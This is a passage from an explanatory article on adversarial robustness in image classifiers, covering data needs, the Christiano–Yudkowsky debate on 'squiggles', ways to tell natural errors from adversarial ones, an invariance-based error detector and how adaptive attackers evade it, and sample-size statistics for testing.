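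Photographs don't vary like random noise around an average, and the same work describes another kind of data for which a suitable non-linear classifier doesn't need the extra data. The result therefore shows that a robust classifier can need more data, but not that it always will. Still, it suggests that a rare class can have enough pictures for good natural accuracy but too few for robustness.

Experiments on CIFAR-10 also show that more data helps. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Yair Carmon and co-workers added 500,000 web photographs labeled by a network and beat the best earlier robust accuracy by more than 5 points. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), Sven Gowal and co-workers reached 66.10% robust accuracy at a perturbation limit of 8/255, about 9 points above the previous best result that used no outside photographs. They used image generators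 trained only on CIFAR-10, so the generated pictures presumably helped by showing the network more of what lies between the training pictures.

In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and co-workers reached 74% accuracy on adversarially altered CIFAR-10 pictures, a record at the time, by using larger networks and more generated training pictures (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*). Ordinary classifiers get nearly all of the unaltered pictures right, so a large gap remained after years of work, even though the dataset contains only small photographs in ten classes.

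Variety in the training data also matters for robustness. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (2024) found that stronger random alterations to the training pictures considerably improved robustness on long-tailed data, and attributed the gain to more diverse examples. Without enough variety, a network can learn to resist attacks only on its training pictures. Wang and colleagues saw signs of this when they combined adversarial training with balanced softmax. Robustness on test pictures peaked after about 25 passes through the data and then declined, while natural accuracy kept rising.

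### Would enough data and capacity solve it?

In 2018, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about whether adversarial training could remove adversarial errors. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial examples, quotes their exchange. Christiano guessed that classifying every slightly altered picture correctly takes a larger network, and so more data, than classifying most pictures correctly. He thought adversarial training would probably work with a large enough network and enough data. Yudkowsky expected networks trained by gradient descent to keep "weird squiggles", special inputs that look typical but get the wrong answer. He did not think any realistic amount of computing power would remove them.

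The two predictions conflict less than they seem to. Christiano set no limit on how much capacity and data a robust classifier might need. Yudkowsky's prediction was about methods that could compete with ordinary training by the time people build human-level AI, and about squiggles that a powerful intelligence could find. A robust classifier that needed far too much capacity and data to compete with ordinary training would fit both predictions.

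The essay cautiously favours Christiano's view because, in an experiment by Gaziv and colleagues, changes computed for robust networks also altered people's answers. If the only changes that fool a network also fool people, there are no squiggles left to remove. But the changes in the experiment were large and visible, so it provides little evidence about the small changes that still fool the same networks.

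The results of Bartoldson and co-workers partly support both Christiano and Yudkowsky. Robust accuracy kept rising with network size and data, as Christiano expected. But their fitted trend flattens out at about 90%, and they consider it impractical to get far beyond the 74% they reached just by scaling up. They also estimate that people would get only about 90% of such pictures right, because some of the allowed changes spoil a picture this small. So the last 10% may not be a fault of the networks. The gap between 74% and 90% is harder to explain away, and the difficulty of closing it is the kind of obstacle Yudkowsky had in mind.

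In a comment on the essay, a reader also objects that adversarial training may only treat symptoms. Adversarial training requires a list of allowed changes and a correct label for every altered picture. One can assume that small changes to a photograph leave its label the same, but nobody has an equivalent rule for a system that judges whether a plan is good. Even complete success on CIFAR-10 would therefore leave much of the original dispute unresolved.

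### How to tell which error has occurred

Suppose the reserve's staff find a clear picture of a horse labelled "deer" and want to know why. They can start by counting the training pictures that resemble it in class, pose, lighting and background. Scarcity is an unlikely cause if there are hundreds and a likely one if there are two, but even a low count doesn't rule out an attack, since pictures of rare classes can be attacked too.

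Next they can try to undo any small changes to the pixels. The best way is to fetch the original file from the camera. If the original gets the right label and the copy doesn't, the error came from a change in the copy's pixels, which either an attacker or ordinary file compression could have made. If no original exists, they can blur the picture slightly, or shrink it and enlarge it again. If this corrects the label, it suggests that fine detail caused the error. A label that stays wrong doesn't rule out an adversarial change, because such changes can survive this treatment. In the tests by Crawford and colleagues, most adversarial examples kept their wrong label after slight flips, crops and rotations.

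Other photographs of the same horse often help distinguish the two kinds of error. A classifier that hasn't learned what horses look like will probably mislabel many of them, whereas an attacker usually computes a change for a single picture. If only one frame in a burst of ten nearly identical ones gets the wrong label, the staff should examine its pixels. This check fails if someone has altered the object itself, for example with a specially designed sticker.

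The last and most expensive check is to retrain the classifier with more horse pictures and test it on horses from places that supplied no training pictures. If the errors become much rarer, the shortage of horse pictures was a large part of the cause. A second network trained with the same number of extra pictures of other animals would show whether the extra horse pictures made the difference. The staff have to run a new attack on the retrained network to find out whether it also resists attacks, since the old altered picture may no longer fool it just because the weights have changed.

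### One detector for both

In everyday use nobody can go through these steps for every picture. Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019), in *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, proposed an automatic warning that doesn't depend on the type of error. The program classifies a picture and a slightly changed version of it, such as its mirror image, and compares the two sets of probabilities:

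$$D = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{p'_k}$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$ for the original picture and $p'_k$ is the probability for the changed one. If a two-class network gives 90% and 10% for a picture and 85% and 15% for its mirror image, $D$ is about 0.01. If it gives 60% and 40% for the picture and 20% and 80% for the mirror image, $D$ is about 0.38. The detector rejects any picture whose $D$ is above a chosen threshold.

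Bahat and colleagues measured how often a wrongly classified picture gets a higher $D$ than a correctly classified one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On ImageNet, the mirror-image test scored 0.966 for adversarial errors when the attacker could aim for any wrong class. It scored 0.852 for natural errors, hardly better than the 0.842 from using the network's highest probability. A small extra network that compared the outputs for several changed versions of each picture raised the score for natural errors to 0.875.

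The detector is also much weaker against an attacker who knows about it. With a threshold that rejects 1% of correctly classified pictures, such an attacker got past the basic version 93% to 100% of the time with invisible changes. A modified version, which gives most weight to the few most likely classes, let through 53% to 84% of attacks, and the changes had to be large enough to see. That protection applied when the attacker wanted a particular wrong answer. When any wrong answer would do, the attacker needed larger changes than before, but they were still hard to notice.

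Bahat and colleagues did not test rare classes separately, and their method has a weakness there. The detector can catch unstable predictions, but a network trained on many deer and too few horses may consistently label horses as deer. If it labels a horse "deer" with 99% probability, it will probably label the mirror image the same way. The two sets of probabilities then agree, and the detector accepts the error.

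### Why the two errors need different tests

To measure natural errors on horses, the reserve needs enough new pictures of horses. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no errors on $n$ independent pictures is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the statistical rule of three, a classifier that gets all of 30 horse pictures right could still have a true error rate of up to about 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 300 held-out pictures with no errors.

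The pictures also have to be independent. If the 30 came from three bursts of ten nearly identical frames, they are closer to three pictures than to 30, and three successes are compatible with an error rate of up to 63%.

Even a very large number of random pictures is of little use for finding adversarial errors. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes a network from Gilmer and colleagues' sphere experiments that made no errors on 10 million random points. By the rule of three, its error rate on such points was probably below 3 in 10 million, yet it still had adversarial errors.

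Even with the rule of three, a failed attack does not guarantee that a network is robust, because a better attack might have succeeded. Wu and colleagues report that one method for long-tailed data, which rescales the last layer's weights after training, appeared to raise robust accuracy from 29.3% to 39.1% under a PGD attack. Under AutoAttack, accuracy was 28.2%, almost the same as without the method. Rescaling had changed the probabilities that PGD uses to calculate its steps, so the attack moved the pixels in less effective directions.
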